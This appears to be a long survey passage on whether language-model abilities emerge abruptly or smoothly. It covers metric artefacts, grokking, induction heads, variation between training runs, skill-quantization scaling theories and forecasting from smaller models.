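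Suppose that on a multiple-choice question a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 5 percent and puts the other 80 percent on words that aren't valid answers. A larger model has learned to reply with a letter and gives each of the four 24 percent. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.4 because the larger model follows the format better, but both models are still guessing. If a still larger model then learns the subject, accuracy may jump even though the loss had been falling all along.

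*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that researchers should ask how a metric relates to mastery of the task and to a relevant baseline, as well as whether it is continuous. For multiple-choice questions, the gap in probability between the right option and the wrong ones is a better measure than the probability of the right one alone. Edit distance has a similar problem in arithmetic because it gives credit for the first digit of a sum, which a model can often guess from the first digits of the two numbers.

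### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the differences between training runs described earlier came from exact-match scoring. They trained 200 small networks of each size to add long numbers and recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, a continuous measure of the worst mistake. Near the size where the skill appeared, the runs still fell into separate groups of successes and failures.

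They got a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the loss on MMLU formed distinct clusters, and the probability of this happening by chance was below 0.1 percent in a statistical test. The ordinary training loss formed only one cluster. So a single run can jump even under a continuous metric, although the share of successful runs may rise gradually.

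*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, updated in 2026, describes two further studies that seem to disagree. Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a large collection of web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly at a certain size, even when they measured it by loss. Sun and Wang analysed public scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve.

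These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gu and colleagues controlled the training data, so they could see a threshold for one kind of knowledge clearly. Sun and Wang combined models from many developers, with different data and designs. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and a third at 13 billion, the average over all of them rises gradually. Their finding is good evidence that models don't all gain an ability at the same size, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the next model in a particular family will jump.

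Averages over tasks can hide jumps as well. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements happen frequently during training but cancel out in the overall loss. They broke changes in loss into parts and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways, which revealed breakthroughs on arithmetic and English text that the total had hidden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes during training, in continuous measures such as the length and variety of the words a model produces. Several of these measures changed at the same time, so the changes are less likely to be an artefact of any one measure. But both papers concern jumps during training, like grokking, and not jumps between model sizes.

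### Choosing the metric after the fact

Wei defends exact match mainly on the grounds that it often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, he considers partial credit for it unhelpful and arbitrary. The same applies to a program that must run or a proof in which every step must hold. If a model goes from completing 1 percent of such tasks to 80 percent, its usefulness has jumped, even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences.

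This defence supports the claim that abilities can arrive suddenly, but not the claim that nobody could have predicted them. In the table of ten-token answers, a researcher who tracked wrong tokens would have seen steady progress long before exact match rose sharply. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let people predict the strict one, but saw no substantial evidence at the time that it could. Later in 2023, Hu and colleagues provided some evidence that it could, for small models and low success rates.

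The choice of metric also adds to the problem of selection. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though these figures multiply to only 88,000. Even if chance produced an apparent jump in only one combination in a thousand, there would be 88 to choose from. Steinhardt's best-documented example used a metric that made the rise look steeper, though he didn't search through combinations in this way.

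Selection can also work in the other direction. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored tasks that people already regarded as emergent, so some smoothing would be expected even if neither metric were at fault. Suppose noise gives each of 200 tasks a 5 percent chance of an apparent jump under one metric, and an independent 5 percent chance under another. About ten tasks will jump under the first metric, and nine or ten of those will look smooth under the second. Most of the jumps under the second metric would likewise disappear under the first. The effect is weaker, but still present, when both metrics score the same answers, because they share some of the noise.

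A sceptic who tries several metrics can also report only the smoothest curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method is biased towards finding jumps, because it is designed to find examples that improve together. This makes it useful for understanding what a model has learned but unsuitable for estimating how common jumps are. Zhao recommends testing any claim of emergence with a continuous score, questions of similar difficulty and several kinds of prompt. Passing these tests would make an individual claim more credible, but it wouldn't show how often jumps occur.

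To estimate how many tasks have jumps that don't depend on a strict metric, researchers would have to choose a strict metric and a continuous one for every task before seeing the results, then apply both to the whole set. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks jump under exact match, 6 of those also jump under the continuous metric, and another 5 jump only under the continuous metric. The true figure is 11 percent, but re-scoring only the 30 tasks already known to jump would give 6 percent because it would miss the other 5.

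## Controlled experiments on sudden change during training

Re-scoring a finished model can show whether a jump depends on the metric, but not how the ability developed or whether a second training run would have jumped at the same point. Small models are better suited to these questions because they take so little compute to train that researchers can save many copies, called checkpoints, during training and repeat the run with hundreds of seeds. Some are also simple enough for researchers to work out how the network solves a task. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this work to embryology because it studies how the parts of a network form, while most research on the insides of networks resembles adult anatomy.

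### Induction heads

The clearest jump in ordinary language models is in how they use earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, through training. Most were small, with one to six layers, but one series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

Attention heads in a transformer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". This usually takes two heads in different layers. The first labels each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" gets the label "comes after Mrs". At the next "Mrs", the second head finds that label and copies the token that carries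 it. This works even for random pairs of tokens that the model never saw in training. A one-layer model can't normally do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, the researchers compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Before the rise, the ratio was below 1.2.

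This is good evidence of a real jump. The metric is continuous, the rise took up only 1 or 2 percent of training in the large models, and it left a visible bump in the overall loss. Every model with more than one layer showed the jump. Some predictions got worse, however. For example, in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

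Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the rise. They changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token without a second layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. When the researchers switched off induction heads in small trained models, those models lost much of the benefit of earlier text. The evidence is weaker for the large models, because the researchers did not switch off any heads in them and had only 15 checkpoints per run. Other mechanisms that need two layers may have formed at the same time and caused part of the rise.

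*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar event in a simpler setting, where small transformers had to learn labels from examples in the prompt. The loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The networks could then also handle new examples and new pairs of labels.

These results are relevant to Steinhardt's example of few-shot learning, since continuing a pattern from the prompt is a simple form of it. The benefit from earlier text jumped during training, but it ended up at about the same level in models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters, so plotting it against size for the finished models would have given an almost flat line. Since models with about 13 million parameters already form induction heads, the leap in GPT-3's translation scores between 125 million and 350 million parameters probably has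 another explanation.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden result

Later work found gradual progress underlying grokking, which had seemed one of the most abrupt changes on Steinhardt's list. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where 112 is followed by 0. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had been through the training set about 10,000 times.

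The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sums. It treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate *c* a score that is approximately

score(*c*) = Σ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, the weights *α*ₖ are positive, and *k* takes only five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If *c* is the right answer, all five waves are at their peak of 1. With equal weights of 1, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2, because most of the waves are then below zero.

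Knowing the method made it possible to track the network's progress towards it. Nanda and colleagues went back to the checkpoints and calculated the loss in two new ways, once with only the five waves and once with everything except them. The first loss falls as the network gets better at the circular method. The second, which they calculated on the training pairs, rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. They divided training into three phases:

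| Passes through the training set | Loss on new pairs | Loss with only the five waves | Loss without the five waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: building the method | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: removing memorised answers | Suddenly drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network had therefore built most of the method long before its results on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which keeps parameters small, removed the memorised answers that were still interfering. The paper concludes that grokking is not really a sudden shift. Steinhardt co-wrote it a year after listing grokking among his examples of phase transitions.

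But nobody could have used these measures as a warning during the run, because calculating them requires knowing which five waves the network will end up using. Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network, and they acknowledge they could not have predicted when the jump would come. A continuous metric would not have helped either, since the loss on new pairs is continuous and still dropped suddenly. More training data removed the delay, but the losses on old and new pairs then fell sharply together.

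Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found something similar on a task where partial knowledge is useless. The network receives a list of values, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of the values at a few secret positions. With 50 values and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Knowing only two of the three positions gives no better accuracy than guessing, because the third value reverses the answer half the time. Most of the network designs they tried made no visible progress for a long time and then quickly learned the task. In two designs, the error fell steadily from the start.

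A long wait followed by sudden success could mean that the network was searching at random. If so, some runs should succeed early: a random search finishes within a tenth of its median time in about 7 percent of runs, or about 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. The length of a run also depended mainly on its starting parameters, and much less on which training examples it received.

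Their mathematical analysis gives a better explanation, in which training gradually strengthens the network's response to the secret positions while the loss and the error hardly change. For one idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49 percent for almost all of the time before it succeeds. A network can therefore make steady progress while a continuous metric such as loss barely moves, so a flat loss is weak evidence that it is learning nothing.

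### Sudden changes in language

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies grammar, which is much closer to what language models normally learn than arithmetic or secret positions are. It uses masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. One of its measures tracks how closely a network's attention follows the grammatical links between words, such as between a verb and its subject. This measure rose suddenly during training and then levelled off, while the loss kept dropping steeply. A sudden improvement in grammatical ability followed. The paper reports that both sudden changes still appear under continuous metrics.

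Here the internal measure also jumped, whereas the hidden progress in modular addition was gradual, so measuring a network's internals doesn't always reveal gradual progress behind a jump. The internal change did come first, which could give researchers some warning if the same order holds in other models.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) is less convincing. It describes a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The researchers trained it with five random seeds for 600 epochs, or passes through the text, and analysed what it wrote at each checkpoint. The loss changed smoothly throughout, but around epochs 230 to 250 the average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply.

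All of the paper's measures depend on sorting the model's words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if it appears in the training text. This is exact match applied to words, so the objection that strict scoring creates jumps still applies, although the paper presents its measures as continuous and therefore safe from it. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of getting a three-letter word right rises from 12.5 to 51 percent. By default, the model also wrote the character to which it assigned the highest probability, so a small shift in probabilities could change the same word throughout the text.

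The agreement between the measures is weak confirmation, because they all come from the same text and the same sorting of words, and would probably move together even if the sorting had caused the jump. The change also looks more spread out on some measures, since the model's correct vocabulary grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. The experiment does show that what a model writes can change visibly without a clear change in the overall loss. It covers one design and one small collection of text, and the researchers did not test other model sizes or look for a cause inside the network.

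### When the same model sometimes learns and sometimes doesn't

As described in the previous section, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Even among networks of the same size, some succeeded and others failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A scaling curve with one run per size tends to follow the most common result.

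An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a run scores 90 percent if it learns a skill and 5 percent if it doesn't, and that larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that learn the skill (percent) | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Average score (percent) | 9 | 22 | 39 | 56 | 73 | 86 |
| Most common score (percent) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

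A team that trains one model of each size has a 55 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. In nearly all other cases, its curve will go up and down. If two teams both see a clean jump, there is only a 27 percent chance that they see it at the same size. Each might report that the skill requires a particular number of parameters, although nothing special happens at either size.

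More runs would also reveal the skill earlier. A team that trained 20 models with 20 million parameters each would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. The team would then know that a model can learn the skill at a quarter of the size where most runs learn it.

Zhao and colleagues did find a more genuine threshold, but at a smaller size than one would usually infer from a single run. Very small networks never managed the longer sums. Successful runs first appeared suddenly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. On a counting task, one-layer networks failed on long sequences no matter how wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the length they had trained on.

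Larger models can also be less predictable than smaller ones. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent on such sentences. Most networks with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule. Anyone who trained only one network of each size could conclude that doubling the layers had raised the score to 100 percent or lowered it to 0.

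On the counting task, widening the networks at first made success less likely, so the average score across all runs fell before recovering. The average among successful runs rose throughout. A dip in a scaling curve may therefore come from more failed runs, even if the successful runs are improving.

It is harder to say how much this matters for large language models. In the Qwen2.5 experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that one group of the 0.5-billion-parameter copies failed even to give answers in the right format, while every 1.5-billion-parameter copy did at least about as well as guessing. But all the copies of each version started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much complete training runs would differ. Hundreds of complete runs would be far too expensive at that scale.

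### The order in which skills arrive

The order in which models acquire skills may be easier to predict than the timing of a jump. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 simple tasks and publicly available models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from four families and were trained on different mixtures of text. For each model, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which it got at least a fixed share of a task's questions right, usually 80 percent, and ranked the tasks by how early that happened.

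The ten models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was lowest at 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Copying text came early in all the models, and capitalizing letters soon followed. Plurals and other word forms came next, then translation, and many of the tasks that combine several skills came last.

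Some of these combined tasks had known component tasks. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, a model has to form the "-ing" version and capitalize it. Models usually learned the combined task no earlier than either component (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three before both. All three of those involved picking out the first letter of a word or phrase.

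The similarity between models depends on the definition of learning. If a task counts as learned once a model reaches 50 or 80 percent of its own best score, the average correlation falls to between 0.50 and 0.53. Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but their method also puts every task a model never learned in a tie for last place. Hard tasks that two models both fail therefore get similar ranks for both, which probably raises the correlation somewhat.

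The researchers also estimated how a model's accuracy on a combined task changed during training without testing the checkpoints on that task. They recorded the model's internal activity during each task, then estimated the combined task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Averaged over 26 tasks, the estimates explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. They were typically off by 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 points, so combined tasks seem to share something that doesn't appear in the simple tasks that make them up.

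The method makes a prediction about an untested task using the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same point in training. It also needs recordings of the model doing the untested task correctly, so a developer couldn't use it to forecast when a model will first learn a task. A stable order is more practical because it suggests which skills to test for next once a model has acquired the easier ones.

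The study also can't show whether the skills arrived suddenly, because a task would cross the 80 percent mark at some checkpoint whether it improved slowly or jumped. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints per model, which they estimate were roughly 20 billion tokens apart. The rise that Olsson and colleagues observed took about 2.5 billion tokens in total, so it would fit between two of these checkpoints.

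### From training steps to model size

None of these experiments provides a base rate for jumps. Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition because networks were known to grok such tasks, and Barak and colleagues chose a problem that gives no credit for partial knowledge. These tasks help explain why jumps happen, but like Steinhardt's four examples, they are not a random sample. The induction-head study is less selective because its jump appeared in the overall loss on ordinary text. It was the only such bump in the loss curves, although the researchers note that the effect of learning a narrower skill, such as arithmetic, would be too small to see there.

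Whether a jump during training also appears as a jump between model sizes depends on when developers stop training. Suppose a small model suddenly learns a skill after 400 billion tokens, a medium one after 300 billion and a large one after 200 billion. If developers train all three on 250 billion tokens, only the large model has the skill, and a plot against size shows a jump. The plot is flat if they train all three on 100 billion tokens, because no model has learned the skill yet, or on 500 billion, because every model has.

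## Theories of how many small jumps make a smooth curve

A narrow skill affects only a small share of the text that a language model has to predict, so the total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory that yields a scaling law. If the theory is right, reports of jumps and reports of smooth progress may describe the same process at different levels of detail.

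### Learning one skill at a time

The theory assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. The skills, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta, range from recalling a fact to carrying out a calculation. They rank the skills by how often text requires them, and assume that a random token requires the *k*-th skill with probability

*p(k)* = *k*^−(*a*+1) / *Z*

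where *a* is a positive constant and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *a* is 0.1, about 9 percent of tokens require the first skill and 0.75 percent require the tenth.

Suppose the average loss on a token is *h* if the model lacks the necessary skill and *l* if it has it. A model with the first *n* skills then has an average loss of *l*, plus an extra *h* − *l* on every token that requires a skill further down the list:

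*L(n)* = *l* + (*h* − *l*) × [*p*(*n*+1) + *p*(*n*+2) + …]

When *n* is large, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve *x*^−(*a*+1) / *Z* from *n* onwards, which is *n*^−*a* / (*aZ*). This gives

*L(n)* − *l* ≈ (*h* − *l*) × *n*^−*a* / (*aZ*)

The removable part of the loss therefore falls as *n*^−*a*. With *a* = 0.1, doubling the number of skills cuts it by about 7 percent (2^−0.1 ≈ 0.933).

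| Skills learned | Removable loss still left | Tokens that require the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 1 in 150 |
| 100 | 60% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 38% | 1 in 270,000 |

When a model with 1,000 skills learns one more, the remaining loss falls by only about 0.01 percent, too little to see on a plot. But on the one token in 21,000 that requires the new skill, the loss drops from *h* to *l* in a single step.

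To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters can then hold twice as many skills, so the loss falls with model size at the same rate, *a*. For data, they assume a model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill to learn it. Later skills are rarer, so learning twice as many takes 2^(*a*+1) times as much text, or 2.14 times if *a* is 0.1. The exponent for data should therefore be *a* / (*a* + 1), slightly lower than the one for parameters.

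### Evidence that skills arrive whole

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task that met its assumptions. The task had 500 subtasks, each a puzzle with three secret positions like the one Barak and colleagues used, and the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that many jumps can add up to a scaling law, but not that they do so in language, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

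Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. To explain this, they borrowed terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many.

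The explanation is consistent, but token predictions would also improve at several model sizes if models learned gradually and had no separate skills. The sudden drops are not conclusive either, because there was only one training run per model size, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that noise could have caused some of the drops.

They also tried to find the skills inside the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated how training would adjust its parameters to improve each prediction further, then grouped the tokens with similar adjustments. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. However, according to Liu and colleagues, the groups this method finds often don't correspond to recognisable skills.

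If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank at the same rate as the usefulness of skills. The expected slope was −1.08 and the measured one was −1.24, a difference that Michaud and colleagues consider within the margin of error of at least 0.2. But that margin is too wide for a serious test, because a slope of −1.24 implies that doubling the number of skills cuts the removable loss by 15 percent, while a slope of −1.08 implies a cut of less than 6 percent. On the artificial task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

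The theory's predictions about exponents have also had mixed results. A higher exponent means that the loss falls faster:

| Exponent | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, training steps | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia, training steps | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, training data | 0.25 | 0.28 |

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model in which, with some common training methods, each new skill takes about the same time to learn however rare it is, so the two exponents are equal. This model changes when skills are learned but still assumes that they are separate.

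A rival theory doesn't assume hidden jumps. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss falls with more data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of training models on two very different collections of text. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence of hidden jumps, though the theory doesn't rule them out.

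*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to motivate a scaling law for developers who have run out of new text. In this law, the benefit of a bigger model depends on how much text is available. This use of the quantization model requires only that the number of skills grows with parameters and data, so its success would provide little evidence about whether models learn each skill suddenly.

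### Tasks that need several skills at once

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many tasks require several skills at once. Suppose a task requires five skills, which a family of models learns at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. If each skill earned a fifth of the marks, models of those sizes would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. If marks were given only for completing the whole task, they would score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent.

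In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed something similar in a small image generator. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but left out some combinations, including small blue triangles. Around the 20th pass through the data, the generator learned to produce combinations that differed from its training pictures in one property. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly began to produce small blue triangles, which differed in two.

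The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score jumped, while a score that added up progress on the three properties rose smoothly. The jump therefore came partly from multiplying probabilities, as it does with exact match on long answers. There was also a bottleneck, because the generator didn't reliably get the colour right until late in training.

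They generalised this with a simple formula. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each missing skill in any period of training, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all *n* skills after *t* periods is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*]^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, the chances in percent are:

| Periods of training | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 41 | 65 | 79 | 88 | 96 | 99 |
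| All five skills | 1 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 81 | 93 |

The combined ability takes 20 periods to become more likely than not, compared with seven for a single skill. Whether its curve is also steeper depends on the axis. It is shallower on a linear axis, since going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 27 periods for five skills and 21 for one. On a logarithmic axis it is much steeper, because training time has to grow only fourfold, compared with 22-fold for one skill. But these curves are averages over many runs. In a single run, the whole ability appears when the model learns the last of the five skills.

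Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also conclude that models learn combinations of skills later than single skills, but not that performance on combinations rises more steeply. They assume that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the text follow its excess loss, the part above the minimum any model could reach. A model that makes mistakes on 2 percent of passages makes at least one mistake in up to 10 percent of groups of five passages. To lower that upper limit to 2 percent, it has to cut its mistakes on single passages to 0.4 percent.

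Their theorem uses this reasoning to show that if the excess loss falls to a fifth, the performance guarantee that held for most single skills will hold for most sets of five. In the scaling law for Chinchilla, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve the excess loss. Extending the guarantee to pairs of skills would therefore take ten times the scale, while sets of five would take about 200 times and sets of eight 1,000 times. Plotted against scale on a logarithmic axis, the guarantee for larger sets follows the same curve as the one for single skills, shifted to the right. Arora and Goyal therefore prefer the term "slow emergence". The theorem gives only a minimum level of performance, so models may learn combinations sooner.

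The theory also suggests that new abilities could be common without any jumps. With 10,000 skills, there are around 10³² ways to choose eight in order, far more than the 10¹³ tokens in a large training set. A model that can handle most of these combinations must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

A genuine threshold appears in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), which treats skills as points in a random network. A model can combine skills if chains of links connect them. If *d* is the average number of links per skill, the share *g* of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

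*g* = 1 − e^(−*dg*)

In a very large network, *g* is almost zero until *d* reaches 1, and then it grows quickly. The chance that five random skills all belong to the group is at least 7 percent when *d* is 1.5, 32 percent when it is 2, and 74 percent when it is 3. According to the paper, a task whose questions need different numbers and levels of skills has a smoother curve, because its score averages over several thresholds.

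### What the theories predict about the share of jumps

None of these theories gives a figure for the share of abilities that jump, but they disagree about which abilities should:

| Theory | What should jump | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Every basic skill, and tasks whose skills models learn at about the same size | Runs that partly learn a basic skill, or rare skills that regularly come before common ones |
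| Okawa and colleagues | Mainly tasks that need many skills | Jumps that are just as common on simple tasks, or combinations that come before their parts |
| Arora and Goyal | Nothing has to | Combinations that need far more extra scale than the theorem allows |
| *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* | Narrow tasks more than mixed ones | Narrow tasks that improve as smoothly as mixed ones |

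The earlier evidence doesn't clearly favor any of these theories. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs formed separate groups of successes and failures, as the quantization model would predict. The order in Liu and colleagues' study mostly fits the theories of combined skills. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent tasks fits them less well, since arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share. Multiplying smooth probabilities also can't explain the accelerating curves that Hu and colleagues measured.

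The quantization model is the hardest to refute, because it can explain any smooth curve by assuming that the task depends on more skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They suggest training models of each size several times to see whether the average loss on a token falls smoothly. Researchers would also need to check whether the loss in any single run stops partway down, because an average can hide jumps in single runs.

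### Whether a jump amounts to emergence

Even a real jump may not be emergence in the sense used in complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* argues that the term requires a new and simpler description of what happens inside a system, as when physicists describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass. For a language model, that description would be a small set of internal variables that explIain an ability without reference to billions of individual parameters. A surprising rise in a benchmark score doesn't show that a model has such variables.

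The paper compares some jumps to a computer program that fails until its programmer adds the final piece. The program's performance then improves abruptly, but nobody would call the improvement emergent. A language model could similarly improve abruptly at a task when it learns the last of five skills the task requires.

Conversely, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied built up its method gradually, even though the method can be described with five waves, the kind of simple description that the paper calls for.

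*Large Language Models and Emergence* accepts that some networks may show emergence. One candidate is a model whose loss fell sharply as it formed an internal structure for grammar. Another is a model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and seemed to develop an internal picture of the board. The Othello case involved no increase in scale, and later research suggested that the picture might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

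*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* defends the broader use of the term. It argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network rather than any single neuron, and that nobody can deduce it from the simple arithmetic each neuron performs. It also compares networks to the weather, where tiny differences grow. In one experiment it cites, changing a single parameter by about one ten-billionth at the start of training had as much effect as choosing new starting values for all the parameters.

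This is good reason to doubt that anyone could predict a finished network in detail. There is less reason to expect its abilities to be unpredictable, because scaling laws still hold for these networks, and Liu and colleagues found that different models learn tasks in similar orders.

Not all physicists use the stricter definition either. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its individual parts lack, such as the shininess of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for such novelty. By this definition, the abilities of language models are clearly emergent, since a single neuron can't write a sentence, but so are the abilities of the smallest networks. The definition doesn't distinguish what large models do from what small ones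 do, the comparison that mattered to Steinhardt.

Steinhardt's analogies with physics are weakest where they suggest a fixed threshold. At a given pressure, whether pure ice melts depends only on its temperature, and the melting point is always the same. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that "scale" is not a single quantity like this, because it stands for a vast body of text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. The theory of linked skills comes closest to his example of uranium, where a chain reaction keeps going only if each splitting atom causes at least one more to split on average. But nobody has counted the links between skills in a real language model.

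Biology is a better guide, though it has examples of both abrupt and gradual variation. Cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, while height depends on thousands and varies almost continuously. Steinhardt's biological examples make it plausible that larger models will keep gaining new kinds of ability. But the examples can't show how many of those abilities will appear abruptly, because that depends on how many skills each one needs and how close together models learn them.

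## Whether jumps can be forecast from smaller models

Researchers who record a forecast before they train or test a large model can't choose a metric or curve afterwards to suit the result. A successful forecast also shows that the jump was foreseeable.

### GPT-4's coding scores

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often it would solve the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval. The predictions came from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, and used the formula

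average of −log(pass rate) = *α* × *C*^−*k*

where *C* is the computation used in training and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Suppose a model with a hundred-thousandth of the final computation solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and a model with a thousandth solves it in 5 percent. The negative logarithms are 4.6 and 3.0, a fall of 35 percent for a hundredfold increase. At full computation the formula gives about 1.6, which is a pass rate of 21 percent. A straight line through the two pass rates, on a logarithmic axis for computation, would give only 11 percent.

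OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for four of the others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

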